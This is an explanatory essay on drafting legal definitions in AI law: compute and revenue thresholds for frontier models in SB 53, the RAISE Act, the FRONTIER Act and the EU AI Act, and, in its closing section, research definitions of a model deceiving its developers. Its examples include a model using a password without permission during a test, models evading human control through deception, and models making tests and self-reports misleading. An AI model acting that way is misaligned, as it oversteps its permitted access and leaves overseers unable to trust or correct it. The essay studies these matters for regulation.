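# Defining deception, frontier models and autonomous action in AI law

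## What a legal definition does and how it can reach too far

A legal definition fixes what a word means within a particular statute. Legislatures define words whose everyday meaning is too loose to attach legal consequences to, including many used to describe artificial intelligence (AI). Since 2024, lawmakers in the European Union, several US states and the US Congress have enacted or proposed duties for companies whose AI models use more than a certain amount of computing, deceive the people who built them, or act without human supervision. Few of the terms in these laws and bills had a settled legal meaning beforehand, so the reach of each one depends heavily on how its drafters define them.

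A legal definition describes a trigger, the fact or event that brings a duty into effect, and another provision sets the duty, such as to report, publish, hire an auditor, stop or pay. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable AI models, defines a frontier model (in the US texts, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations), a frontier developer, and a "critical safety incident". A company that meets the developer definition and discovers an event that meets the incident definition has 15 days to report it, or 24 hours if the event poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Penalties run up to $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison of state laws with a federal draft. A developer whose models all fall just below the operations threshold is not subject to the reporting duty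 or the penalties, however dangerous its models are.

Definitions also set a law's scope. Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, distinguished material scope (what the law regulates), personal scope (whom), territorial scope (where) and temporal scope (when). A drafter can get one right and another wrong, for instance by describing the dangerous event well but applying the duty to the wrong companies.

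### Overinclusive and underinclusive definitions

A definition is overinclusive if it covers cases outside its purpose, and underinclusive if it omits cases within it. In *Playing by the Rules* (1991), the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer explained both errors with a restaurant owner who bars dogs after one annoys the customers. The owner wants to prevent annoyance, and "dogs" is a generalization that only roughly matches what causes it.

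| | The purpose calls for covering it | The purpose does not call for covering it |
|---|---|---|
| The words cover it | Correct: a dog that barks and steals food | Overinclusive: a guide dog asleep under the table |
| The words leave it out | Underinclusive: a customer's shrieking parrot | Correct: a quiet diner with no animal |

The sign makes both mistakes at once, which is common. Narrowing it to "barking dogs" would let the guide dog in but still not keep the parrot out. Schauer also argued that a rule functions as a rule only if people follow it even where it serves its purpose badly. The sign adds little if the waiter may decide each time whether a dog is annoying.

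### Rules and standards

A drafter who expects such errors can write either a rule or a standard. A rule states in advance exactly which facts count, as a numerical speed limit does. A standard sets out the aim and leaves the judgment to whoever applies it, as a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed does.

Diver's 1983 article *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* compares three versions of a regulation on retiring airline pilots. The first grounds every commercial pilot at the age of 60. The second grounds any pilot who poses "an unreasonable risk of an accident". The third consists of tables that combine age, experience, blood pressure, eyesight and other measurements. Diver judges them by transparency (whether the words have a well-defined, shared meaning), accessibility (whether people can apply them without great effort) and congruence (whether the results match the policy).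 The age limit is perfectly transparent, but it grounds many safe pilots and may leave some unsafe younger ones in the air. The unreasonable-risk version stays close to the policy, but two officials may read it in opposite ways. The tables may sort pilots accurately but are laborious to use.

Fixing one weakness in a rule tends to create another. If the regulator exempts fit people in their sixties from the age limit, someone has to define "fit", and the same three difficulties apply to the exemption. Diver concluded that greater precision can reduce errors of misapplication, which officials make when they read vague words, but add errors of misspecification, which drafters make when they fail to foresee a case. He also suggested measuring the problem by giving a sample of readers some hypothetical cases and recording how often they agree with one another, how often they reach the answer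 the drafter wanted, and how long they take.

The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) has generally favored precision in agency rules. Diver, who based his article partly on a report for ACUS, argued that the right degree of precision varies from rule to rule. It depends on how much precision improves compliance, how much harm misclassification does, how hard it is for rulemakers to agree on a text, and how much the rule costs to apply.

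Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) added that lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while courts and officials decide most of what a standard requires afterwards. A rule therefore takes more work to write and less to apply, and the extra work is worthwhile where the same question comes up often. On that reasoning AI law needs both. Every developer must determine whether the statute covers each of its models, so there is a strong case for a bright line such as a computing threshold. A standard is better suited to catastrophes involving AI, because they would be rare and probably unlike earlier ones, and a drafter who listed the exact facts in advance would probably get them wrong.

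### Schuett's criteria for a definition of AI

Schuett drew six requirements from EU and US law and from ordinary legislative practice, and then checked existing definitions of AI against them.

| Requirement | What it asks of a definition | Where it comes from | Do AI definitions meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not overinclusive | It leaves out cases that need no regulation | Proportionality | No |
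| Not underinclusive | It includes the cases that do | Effectiveness | No |
| Precise | Readers can tell clearly whether a case falls inside | Legal certainty; vagueness doctrine | No |
| Understandable | Non-experts can, at least in principle, apply it | Legal certainty; vagueness doctrine | Debatable |
| Practicable | Officials can decide with little effort, from information they usually have | Good practice | Debatable |
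| Flexible | It survives technical progress | Good practice | Yes |

In Schuett's examples, a definition based on the ability to achieve goals covers a program that plays games, which nobody needs to regulate. It also leaves out a self-driving car that cannot reliably recognize pedestrians, because that car fails at its goal. Schuett called his verdicts subjective, and a lawyer could dispute several of them. Even so, AI definitions in his table clearly pass only on flexibility, and vagueness helps them do so. A 1960s definition that refers to tasks requiring "intelligence" has lasted because it isn't tied to any technology.

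He recommended that lawmakers stop using "AI" to set the scope of a law and instead name the sources of the risk they want to reduce: particular technical approaches, applications such as facial recognition, or capabilities such as physical interaction with the environment. Recent frontier-model laws partly match this recommendation, since they keep a general definition of an AI model but tie their main duties to a smaller class of models and a list of dangerous events.

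### A survey of one hundred definitions

Weitzel's *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, in the Wayne Law Review, examines 100 regulations, statutes, national strategies and international agreements from 62 jurisdictions and international bodies. Weitzel gathered them from news reports, tracking services, law-firm alerts, think tanks and searches by country, then coded each word of each definition by hand and grouped similar words. Thirty-two of the documents do not define AI. Among the rest, 54 refer to autonomy or decision-making, 48 call AI a "system", 46 mention learning or adapting, 42 mention outputs, 36 compare the machine with a human and 31 rely on "inference".

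Weitzel claims that a quarter of the jurisdictions use definitions that would cover a dollar-store calculator or, in his abstract's version, a sundial. He goes through the definitions element by element. Some require an "engineered" system, and a sundial is engineered because its maker applied principles of astronomy. Others require the system to infer something from its input. A chart that converts cups to liters does that in a minimal sense, because it uses a simple model to derive new information from old.

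The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, is meant to close this gap. Its preamble adds that inference "transcends basic data processing". Weitzel responded by citing Alan Turing's proof that a very simple machine, which reads and changes one symbol at a time on a paper tape, can carry out any computation a computer can. He argued that if every computation reduces to basic steps, the phrase excludes nothing, and the video game Minecraft is an AI system in the EU. This is about the widest reading the text allows. The preamble also excludes systems that run solely on rules written by people, and a court could use that exclusion to exempt much ordinary software.

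The word "system" extends a law's reach in a different way. None of the documents Weitzel reviewed defines it. He imagined an app that hires outdoor workers and consults a separate weather app to estimate how many it needs. EU law treats the hiring app as high-risk. If the two apps form one system, the weather app's maker may owe duties under a law about hiring, possibly without knowing that the hiring app exists.

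A broad definition can still leave out systems it should cover. Several definitions follow a 2019 text from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and cover systems that pursue "human-defined objectives". Read literally, that phrase excludes a system pursuing a goal that no person set, which is one of the cases that most worries regulators. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology adapted the same text but dropped "human-defined", leaving only "a given set of objectives".

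Weitzel did not claim a comprehensive sample, and he was the only coder. Readers cannot reproduce his estimate of a quarter for the claim about calculators, because the methodology section he cites for it reports how often each element appears but not how many definitions would cover a calculator. He set out to collect measures that governments had enacted or adopted, but his appendix includes bills such as Canada's C-27. The share of documents with no definition is also less alarming than it looks. At least five of the 32 documents are Chinese, and some of those regulate a named kind of service, such as algorithmic recommendation, and may not need a general definition of AI.

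Many of the remaining documents are strategies and declarations that don't oblige companies to do anything, so a national strategy whose definition accidentally includes sundials does not harm sundial makers. Weitzel similarly conceded that the loose meaning of "system" in the EU Act is unlikely to matter unless one of the connected systems is high-risk, because the heavy duties begin with high-risk systems.

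### Fair notice

A definition can also be so unclear that a court refuses to enforce it. Under the US vagueness doctrine, which rests on the constitutional guarantee of due process, a law is invalid if people "of common intelligence must necessarily guess at its meaning" (*Connally v. General Construction Co.*, 1926). The EU counterpart is the principle of legal certainty, which requires that people be able to find out precisely what their obligations are. Vagueness is separate from overinclusion, since a definition such as "every computer program" is clear but far too broad. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court tolerated more vagueness in laws with civil penalties than in criminal laws, reasoning that imprecision does less damage there. It requires more clarity when a law affects speech.

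### Matching the trigger to the duty

As a working principle, the heavier a legal duty is, the narrower the definition that triggers it should be, because each needless application imposes a greater burden. Diver observed that concern about over- and underinclusion dominates where misclassification has especially serious consequences, and gave the death penalty as an example.

Suppose a borderline case has probability p of being the kind the law was written for. Let c be the loss from imposing the duty on a harmless case, and h the loss from leaving a harmful case alone. Covering the case is worthwhile when p × h is greater than (1 − p) × c, or equivalently when p is greater than c / (c + h). As an invented example, if a needless report causes a loss of 1 and a missed one causes a loss of 99, the law should require a report whenever the chance of real danger exceeds 1 percent. If a needless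 shutdown and a missed one each cause a loss of 99, the law should require a shutdown only when that chance exceeds 50 percent.

The formula also shows the main objection to the principle. Weitzel recommended overinclusive definitions for autonomous weapons, where the duties would presumably be severe, because developers might engineer around a narrow definition and the result could be disastrous. Here h has risen along with c, so the threshold may not move at all. The principle is safest for comparing duties aimed at the same danger. Where that danger is extreme, a law can apply a light duty broadly, so that officials learn of problems early, and reserve the drastic power for fewer cases.

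The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a bill pending in Congress, would require AI developers to report incidents and undergo independent audits. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's summary, it would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model if the Secretary finds that the activity "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), also pending, would require the companies it covers to maintain the technical means to shut down their systems, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown when a system causes certain catastrophic incidents.

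Suppose a frontier model uses a password without permission during an internal test, and staff cut it off before it does any damage. If a law required a report and the episode turned out to be a misconfigured test, the company would have lost some staff time and the government would have received a report it didn't need. If no report was required and the behavior was real, officials would have missed an early warning. A broad trigger therefore makes sense for reporting. A shutdown order on the same facts, however, could cut off every business that relies on the model, even though nobody was harmed. Both bills follow the principle by reserving their orders for much graver events.

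The two Acts narrow the power in different ways, however. An order under the Kill Switch Act requires that a system has already caused an incident, which limits mistaken orders but means that the order comes only after the first catastrophe. An order under the FRONTIER Act can come earlier, but it depends on how an official interprets "imminent". In Diver's terms, the FRONTIER Act risks misapplication in order to avoid misspecification. That seems the better choice for a power meant to prevent a disaster, provided a court can review the official's finding quickly.

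Reporting is a light duty, but short deadlines and large penalties make it heavier. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that New York and Illinois allow penalties of up to $3 million for subsequent violations and give developers 72 hours to report, while California ordinarily gives 15 days. A company with three days to decide whether an event counts has little time to get legal advice, so it will probably report anything doubtful. Too many doubtful reports could make the serious ones harder to spot. The definition of a reportable event can therefore be broad, but it has to be clear.

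One definition may also trigger several duties. The Great American AI Act, a federal discussion draft from 2026, defines a critical safety incident without requiring that anyone was harmed. That breadth suits the report the draft requires. But the same event could lead the federal AI standards center to order an extra audit, with access to the developer's unredacted records. A drafter who tests a definition only against the least demanding duty will make it too broad for the others.

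### The main texts and their status

Three US state measures, two federal bills and one EU regulation contain most of the wording at issue. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026). In the EU, a July 2026 amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

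The federal position is less settled. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act, possibly without its Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would override only less strict state laws, expand incident reporting, and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build new models. Any bill not enacted before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

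| Text | Latest status, to December 2026 | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents, ordinarily within 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026 | Enacted; takes effect January 1, 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Passed the legislature; awaiting the governor's signature in mid-2026 | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours and undergo independent audits |
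| EU AI Act | In force since August 2024; main high-risk duties postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | For the most capable general-purpose models: assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Pending bill, under revision | Report incidents and undergo independent audits; obey emergency orders from the Secretary of Commerce |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Pending bill | Maintain the technical means to shut a system down; obey shutdown orders |

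## Choosing which models and developers are covered

Most of the models a frontier law will govern do not yet exist when the legislature votes, so drafters cannot list them by name. Instead, they set a threshold on something measurable that tends to accompany dangerous capability. Texts since 2023 have used seven such measures: training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model), training cost, the developer's revenue, the developer's spending on AI, the model's measured capability, its number of users, and designation by a regulator.

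SB 53 includes criteria that can be used to compare these measures. The statute, reproduced in a database of AI legislation as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a yearly review of its definitions. California's Department of Technology must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply to it, how complicated that is to determine, and whether anyone besides the developer can verify it. A measure can do well on all three criteria and still be a poor indicator of danger.

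### Training compute

Engineers count training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP). For an ordinary language model they estimate it with a short formula:

C = 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The factor of 6 is an approximation. Each parameter is used in about two operations when the model processes a token, and in about four more when the training software works out how to adjust that parameter. For models that use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, N counts only the parameters in use.

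A developer chooses a model's parameter count (N) and amount of training data (D) before paying for the training run, so it can predict whether the model will cross a compute threshold. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, treats this predictability as a main advantage of compute thresholds, along with the ease of measuring compute.

SB 53 counts fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications together with the original training run toward its threshold of 10^26 operations. Suppose a company trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens. That takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 operations, 4 percent below the threshold. If the company then uses another 10^25 operations on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the software adjusts it according to its scores,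 the total rises to 1.06 × 10^26 and the model becomes a frontier model. Anything beyond 4 × 10^24 operations of later training would have been enough, so a routine update could bring a model that is already on sale within the law, and a company near the threshold has to keep a running total.

The rule works less well when two companies share the training. If one company publishes its model after the original run and another does the reinforcement learning, the result still appears to be a frontier model, because the definition adds the computing power used in both stages. But SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold. The first company used 9.6 × 10^25 operations and the second used 10^25, so neither meets the threshold alone. On a literal reading, the model would have no frontier developer. A drafter could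 close the gap by assigning the duties to whoever takes the total past the threshold, but a small firm that adds a little training to someone else's large model would then bear all of them.

Outsiders also find compute harder to verify than the formula suggests, because only the developer has the training records. Epoch AI, a research organization that maintains a database of AI models, compiled a list of models above 10^25 operations by looking for those that scored at least as well as the weakest of three known to exceed that threshold (the original GPT-4, Inflection-2 and Gemini Ultra). For several candidates, the developers had published too little for a direct estimate. Outsiders may therefore have to infer compute from capability, even though lawmakers use compute because capability is hard to measure. A regulator with the power to inspect the records would not need to make that inference.

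The larger weakness of compute thresholds is that they use compute as a proxy for capability, and capability as a proxy for risk. As training methods improve, developers can reach the same capability with less compute, so a fixed threshold starts to miss models it was meant to cover. In the opinion piece *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Maldonado adds that reasoning models do much of their computing when they answer a query, and a training threshold doesn't count that compute.

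Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) make a broader criticism in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*. They argue that regulators are drawn to compute and model size because these are easy to define and measure, but that they are often poor proxies for the harms of particular applications. For example, the same model can screen job applicants or write children's stories. The criticism matters most for laws about discrimination, privacy or consumer protection. Frontier laws address weapons assistance, cyberattacks and loss of control, which depend more directly on the model's capabilities.

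### Distilled models

Distillation means training a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". The student can gain much of the teacher's ability at a fraction of the cost and stay far below any compute threshold.

Suppose the company in the earlier example uses its finished model as a teacher, generating 10 trillion tokens of text with it and training a 30-billion-parameter student model on that text. Training the student takes 6 × (3 × 10^10) × 10^13 = 1.8 × 10^24 operations, less than 2 percent of the California threshold. Generating the text takes about two operations per teacher parameter per token, or 8 × 10^24 operations. SB 53 does not mention computing used to generate training data, but even if a court counted it, the total would be 9.8 × 10^24 operations, less than a tenth of the threshold.

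The company remains a frontier developer because it trained the teacher. However, SB 53 requires transparency reports and incident reports only for frontier models, so neither duty would cover the student. If a different company built the student from text it had bought or collected, and had never trained a large model itself, it would have no duties under SB 53.

Maldonado groups distillation with pruning, which removes parameters from a model, and quantization, which stores them less precisely. SB 53 may treat these techniques differently. A pruned model is a modified version of the original, so the compute used for the original arguably still counts, while a distilled model usually starts as a separate model. If two companies sold small models of equal ability, the law might therefore cover only the company that used pruning.

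Adding the teacher's training compute to the student's would solve this but cover too many models. A small program that completes sentences on a phone would count as a frontier model if its maker had used a frontier teacher. New York's RAISE Act originally covered distilled models, but according to Maldonado, the March 2026 amendments removed them and adopted California's language. A narrower provision could cover only distilled models that retain the teacher's dangerous capabilities. Someone would have to test for those capabilities, but only in a limited group of models, and they could compare each model with its teacher.

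### Training cost, revenue and development spending

Training cost measures roughly what compute does, but in dollars, so it changes with the price of computing. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to value their training compute at the average market price of cloud computing when training started. Regulators would not have had to work out what a company paid for its own chips, but outsiders would still have needed to know the amount of compute to check the cost.

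A cost floor also makes the effective compute threshold change with the price of compute, without anyone deciding to change it. At $1 per 10^18 operations, 10^26 operations cost $100 million. If the market price falls to 50 cents, a model needs 2 × 10^26 operations to reach that cost.

Revenue measures a company's ability to bear the burden of regulation. Accountants already calculate it, auditors check it, and listed companies publish it. SB 53 uses it to define a "large frontier developer" as a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. The law's review section describes the category as meant for "well-resourced" developers.

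But a laboratory can be rich without selling anything. Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024 to do research before releasing products, reached a reported valuation of $32 billion in 2025. It has not disclosed whether it has trained a model above 10^26 operations. If a laboratory like this trained such a model, SB 53 would require it to report critical safety incidents. But only developers above the revenue threshold must also publish a safety framework and send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. A laboratory with no customers uses its models in-house, so the revenue test would exempt it from the reports most relevant to its activities.

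The draft Great American AI Act would have left a larger gap in coverage. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the draft counted a company as a frontier developer only if its revenue exceeded $50 million, whereas the state laws use revenue only to identify large frontier developers. A laboratory with no sales would have had no obligations under the draft's frontier-model provisions.

According to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, the sponsors later split that draft into 11 bills and put the safety provisions in a separate bill. That bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), has no revenue condition in its lowest tier and adds a test of AI-related development spending to the two tiers above it. Spending is a better indicator than revenue of the capability lawmakers want to identify, since money spent on training makes a model more capable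 whether or not the product sells.

The Act counts spending on AI development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security and evaluation, regardless of how the company treats it for accounting or tax purposes. A company therefore can't lower its total by recording a cost as an investment. Few outsiders could calculate that total, because companies use many data centers both to train models and to serve customers. The definition doesn't mention serving customers, so each company would have to divide the cost itself. The definition also isn't limited to frontier models, so a frontier developer's spending on warehouse robots could count toward the threshold.

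The new test only partly solves the problem of laboratories without sales. A "large frontier developer" must have had both more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI-related spending over the preceding 36 months. A laboratory that had spent $3 billion and earned nothing would stay in the lowest tier, with no duty to publish a framework or hire an auditor. The simplest fix would be to drop the revenue condition for large frontier developers, because a company that can spend $1 billion on AI can afford an audit.

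Any financial test also depends on which companies are counted together. SB 53 defines an affiliate as a person who controls, is controlled by or is under common control with another, "directly or indirectly". The FRONTIER Act refers only to control through an intermediary, so read literally it leaves out a subsidiary that its parent owns directly, which is probably the most common arrangement. A court might read the definition to fit its obvious purpose, but drafters should not rely on that, because the omission could let a company divide its revenue and spending between two entities.

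### Capability, users and designation

A capability test directly measures what a model can do. It stays accurate when engineers get the same performance from less compute, and it would cover a distilled model that retained its teacher model's abilities. However, a developer cannot run the test until the model exists, so it gives little warning before training and is hard to use to regulate the training itself.

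The result also depends on how the model is tested. General-purpose models have no single task to score, and Wang and colleagues report that the link between benchmark results and performance on real tasks is often tenuous. An outside evaluator with access to the model can repeat a test more easily than reconstruct someone else's training run. But a company that doesn't want the law to cover its model has a reason to seek a low score, for instance by testing the model without the software tools its customers will use. A capability definition therefore needs to specify the test conditions as well as the score.

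The number of users measures exposure. Annex XIII of the EU AI Act lists the numbers of registered business users and registered end users among its factors, and it presumes a high impact on the EU market once a model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users there. The developer knows these figures and a regulator can request them, but they exist only after release. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* considers user numbers helpful for harms that grow with use but too uninformative to serve as the only test. A model can cause harm by helping a single user make a weapon, or by escaping control during internal testing, before anyone outside the company uses it.

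Under designation, an authority decides which models or developers are covered. The European Commission may classify a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of models that meet the main definition. It may do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. Designation can catch a dangerous model that falls below every numerical threshold. However, a developer may not know its status until the authority decides, and the authority can act only on models it knows about.

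Another form of designation could be based on the US Toxic Substances Control Act. The Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of chemicals that companies have manufactured in the country, and any chemical not on the list counts as "new" and requires clearance. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* considers a similar approach to AI, in which a model would count as "frontier" until regulators understood its capabilities. This approach comes closest to the ordinary meaning of "frontier", but it would need a procedure for deciding when a model is well understood and a way to handle models that regulators understand well and still consider dangerous.

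### How drafts combined the measures

Since each measure fails differently, most drafts use more than one. Joining them with "or" widens the definition and protects against underinclusion, while joining them with "and" narrows it and protects against overinclusion.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, contained two definitions of a "dual-use foundation model". The first covered models trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that performed well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or could easily be modified to do so. These tasks included helping non-experts make weapons and evading human control through deception. A model qualified even if its developer had added safeguards against those uses.

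That standard stated the order's aim, but companies could not easily tell whether they met it, so the order added a temporary numerical rule for when they had to report. Until the Department of Commerce wrote technical conditions, the reporting duties applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data consisted primarily of biological sequences. The threshold was lower for biological models because a specialized one might be dangerous even when trained with a thousandth of the computation.

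As SB 1047 moved through the legislature, the word joining the criteria in its definition of a "covered model" changed from "or" to "and". The version the California Senate passed in May 2024 covered a model if it was trained with more than 10^26 operations, or with enough compute that a person could reasonably expect it to perform as well as a 10^26 model from 2024. The second criterion was meant to cover efficient future models, but it had a practical flaw because developers might have had to compare their models with a 2024 model that nobody had released. The first model above 10^26 in Epoch AI's data is Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025.

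After critics argued that the bill would stifle innovation, the Assembly replaced the performance alternative with a cost condition. The final text covered a model trained with more than 10^26 operations only if the training also cost more than $100 million. It also covered a model made by fine-tuning a covered model, if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. At 2024 prices the $100 million condition excluded nothing, because any training run above 10^26 operations already cost more than that. As prices fell, the condition would have exempted more and more large models, whereas the performance alternative had been meant to cover capable models even if they were cheap to train. The bill fixed the dollar figures in the statute but let an agency revise the compute thresholds.

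Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines by comparison with the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has these capabilities. As Maldonado explains, a developer may rebut the presumption by demonstrating that its model is less capable than the leading models. The presumption gives early notice and puts the burden of proof on the developer, which has the best information. The 400-billion-parameter model would meet the threshold after its original training run, when it was still outside California's definition. The distilled student model would not, though the Commission could designate it as posing systemic risk.

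The FRONTIER Act returns to 10^26 and relies on company size to distribute the duties:

- Every frontier developer publishes transparency reports and reports critical safety incidents.
- A large frontier developer also publishes a safety framework, registers with the Department of Commerce and undergoes an annual compliance audit.
- A very large frontier developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI-related spending over 36 months, must also retain a licensed verification organization with continuing access to its records.

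Saxena described the bill as basing obligations on what a system can do. The sponsors' announcement, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, 2026), instead describes requirements tiered by developer size, and the bill's text supports that description. None of the three tiers requires a capability test.

| Text | Test for the model | Test for the developer |
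|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, temporary test (revoked) | More than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 with primarily biological sequence data | None |
| SB 1047, May 2024 version | More than 10^26, or expected performance equal to a 10^26 model from 2024 | None |
| SB 1047, final version (vetoed) | More than 10^26 and more than $100 million; for a fine-tuned covered model, at least 3 × 10^25 and more than $10 million | None |
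| California SB 53 | More than 10^26, including later training | Large: more than $500 million in annual revenue |
| New York RAISE Act (as amended) and Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26, as in California | Separate category for large developers |
| EU AI Act | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10^25; or designation | None |
| Great American AI Act (discussion draft) | More than 10^26 | More than $50 million in revenue for every frontier developer |
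| FRONTIER Act (pending) | More than 10^26, including later training | Large: more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending over 36 months. Very large: more than $5 billion and at least $10 billion |

The version of the FRONTIER Act on Representative Trahan's website also has cross-reference errors. It defines a frontier developer by reference to "subsection (l)" and lets an official raise the figures in subsections (l), (o) and (v), but its definitions are numbered. The letters seem to be left over from an earlier draft, since L is the twelfth letter of the alphabet and the definition of a frontier model is now paragraph 12. The threshold appears in the file's text as "10✖26", which would mean 260 operations. This may only be a file conversion error, since the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office gives 10²⁶. Anyone borrowing the language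 should check it against the official print.

### How many models exceed a fixed threshold

Maldonado claims that the numerical definitions have no strong technical basis, but there was at least a reason for choosing 10^26 operations. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, the most capable models at the time had used about 5 × 10^25 operations or fewer, so the threshold marked the next step beyond familiar models. A threshold chosen for that reason will become outdated.

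Epoch AI projects that, if current trends continue, around 30 notable models will have been trained with more than 10^26 operations by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The number would nearly double each year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) uses Epoch's data to model how training compute will be distributed across future releases, then counts the models above each threshold. It forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed the EU's lower threshold of 10^25 operations by the end of 2028.

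Epoch's projection covers publicly announced, notable models that involve a new training run and whose compute Epoch can estimate. It leaves out some models that a law might cover, including unannounced models that a company uses internally, and it may miss older models that later training has pushed over the compute threshold. The figures count models rather than regulated companies, and one developer may release many models.

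Maldonado sees the growth as evidence of overinclusion, since a category intended for a handful of systems would contain hundreds. Whether that is right depends on the law's purpose. If a model trained with 10^26 operations can help someone make a biological weapon, it can still do so after 200 others exist, and a law aimed at that capability should still cover it. SB 53's stated aim, however, is to track the "very most advanced" systems without burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. By 2030 a fixed threshold would probably work against that aim and miss efficient models that do the same things with less compute.

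### Regulating the developer instead of the model

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in 2025, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued that frontier regulation should instead focus on the large companies that develop the most powerful AI. They argued that a characteristic of the company, such as its total spending on AI research and development, could trigger regulation. Banking and insurance laws often work this way, supervising an institution rather than approving each of its products.

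The approach avoids several of the difficulties described above. A company that spends billions on AI stays covered if it distills a model, splits its training into stages or shifts computing from training to answering queries. Supervisors can also examine matters that go beyond any single model, such as whether the company protects its research from theft or how its staff use unreleased systems. A company's spending also usually changes more slowly than its list of models, so the company and the regulator can predict who will be covered.

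One objection to choosing developers by size is that small companies can also produce dangerous models. A small company could remove a published model's safeguards, or distill a capable model, without approaching a spending threshold. SB 53's findings state that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may require further legislation. A size test can also cover too many companies, since a large company may spend heavily on AI that recommends films or sorts parcels. A law that used total AI spending would need another condition to exclude such companies.

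Other critics of compute thresholds propose alternatives besides company size. Maldonado wants the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to develop a regularly updated definition based on dangerous capabilities. Wang and colleagues recommend regulating uses and impacts, and considering everyone in the chain that leads to a harm. Their approach works well when a business uses AI to choose employees or tenants, but less well when a model evades its developer's controls before release, because there is no customer or particular use to regulate.

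SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act already combine the two approaches, because a company must train a frontier model to be covered and its size then determines the extent of its duties. Many of those duties still apply only to frontier models. SB 53, for instance, encourages but does not require frontier developers to report critical safety incidents involving their other foundation models. Making those reports mandatory, and widening the definition of an incident to match, would cover a distilled model whose developer had also trained the frontier model it was distilled from. Covering models distilled by companies that have never crossed the threshold would still require a capability test or designation.

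## Defining deception of developers by a model

A law on AI models must define which models it covers and which behavior triggers a duty, such as a model deceiving its developer. Developers learn what a model can do and what it has done from tests, logs and the model's own reports. A model that makes these sources misleading can hide a danger from the people best placed to stop it. SB 53 requires developers to report some cases of this but does not define deception. Researchers' definitions differ mainly on whether a deceiver must intend to mislead.

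### Research definitions

The traditional definition of deception is "to cause to believe what is false". Critics consider it too broad because it covers honest mistakes, as Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues explain in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025). Some philosophers therefore require intention, but this requirement is hard to apply to software because researchers disagree on whether AI systems have beliefs or intentions.

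In *AI Deception* (2023), Park, Goldstein and colleagues defined deception as the "systematic inducement of false beliefs" to achieve some outcome other than truth. A system meets this definition if its regular behavior tends to give people false beliefs and results from optimizing for something besides accuracy, such as winning a game or pleasing a user. The system doesn't need to have beliefs or goals. They argued that what matters for assessing risk is whether people would call the same behavior deceptive in a human.

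Francis Rhys Ward and three co-authors instead kept belief and intention but defined both in terms of behavior. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate the definition. One party, S, deceives another, T, about a statement if three conditions hold:

- S intentionally causes T's decision.
- T has a false belief about the statement.
- S does not believe the statement.

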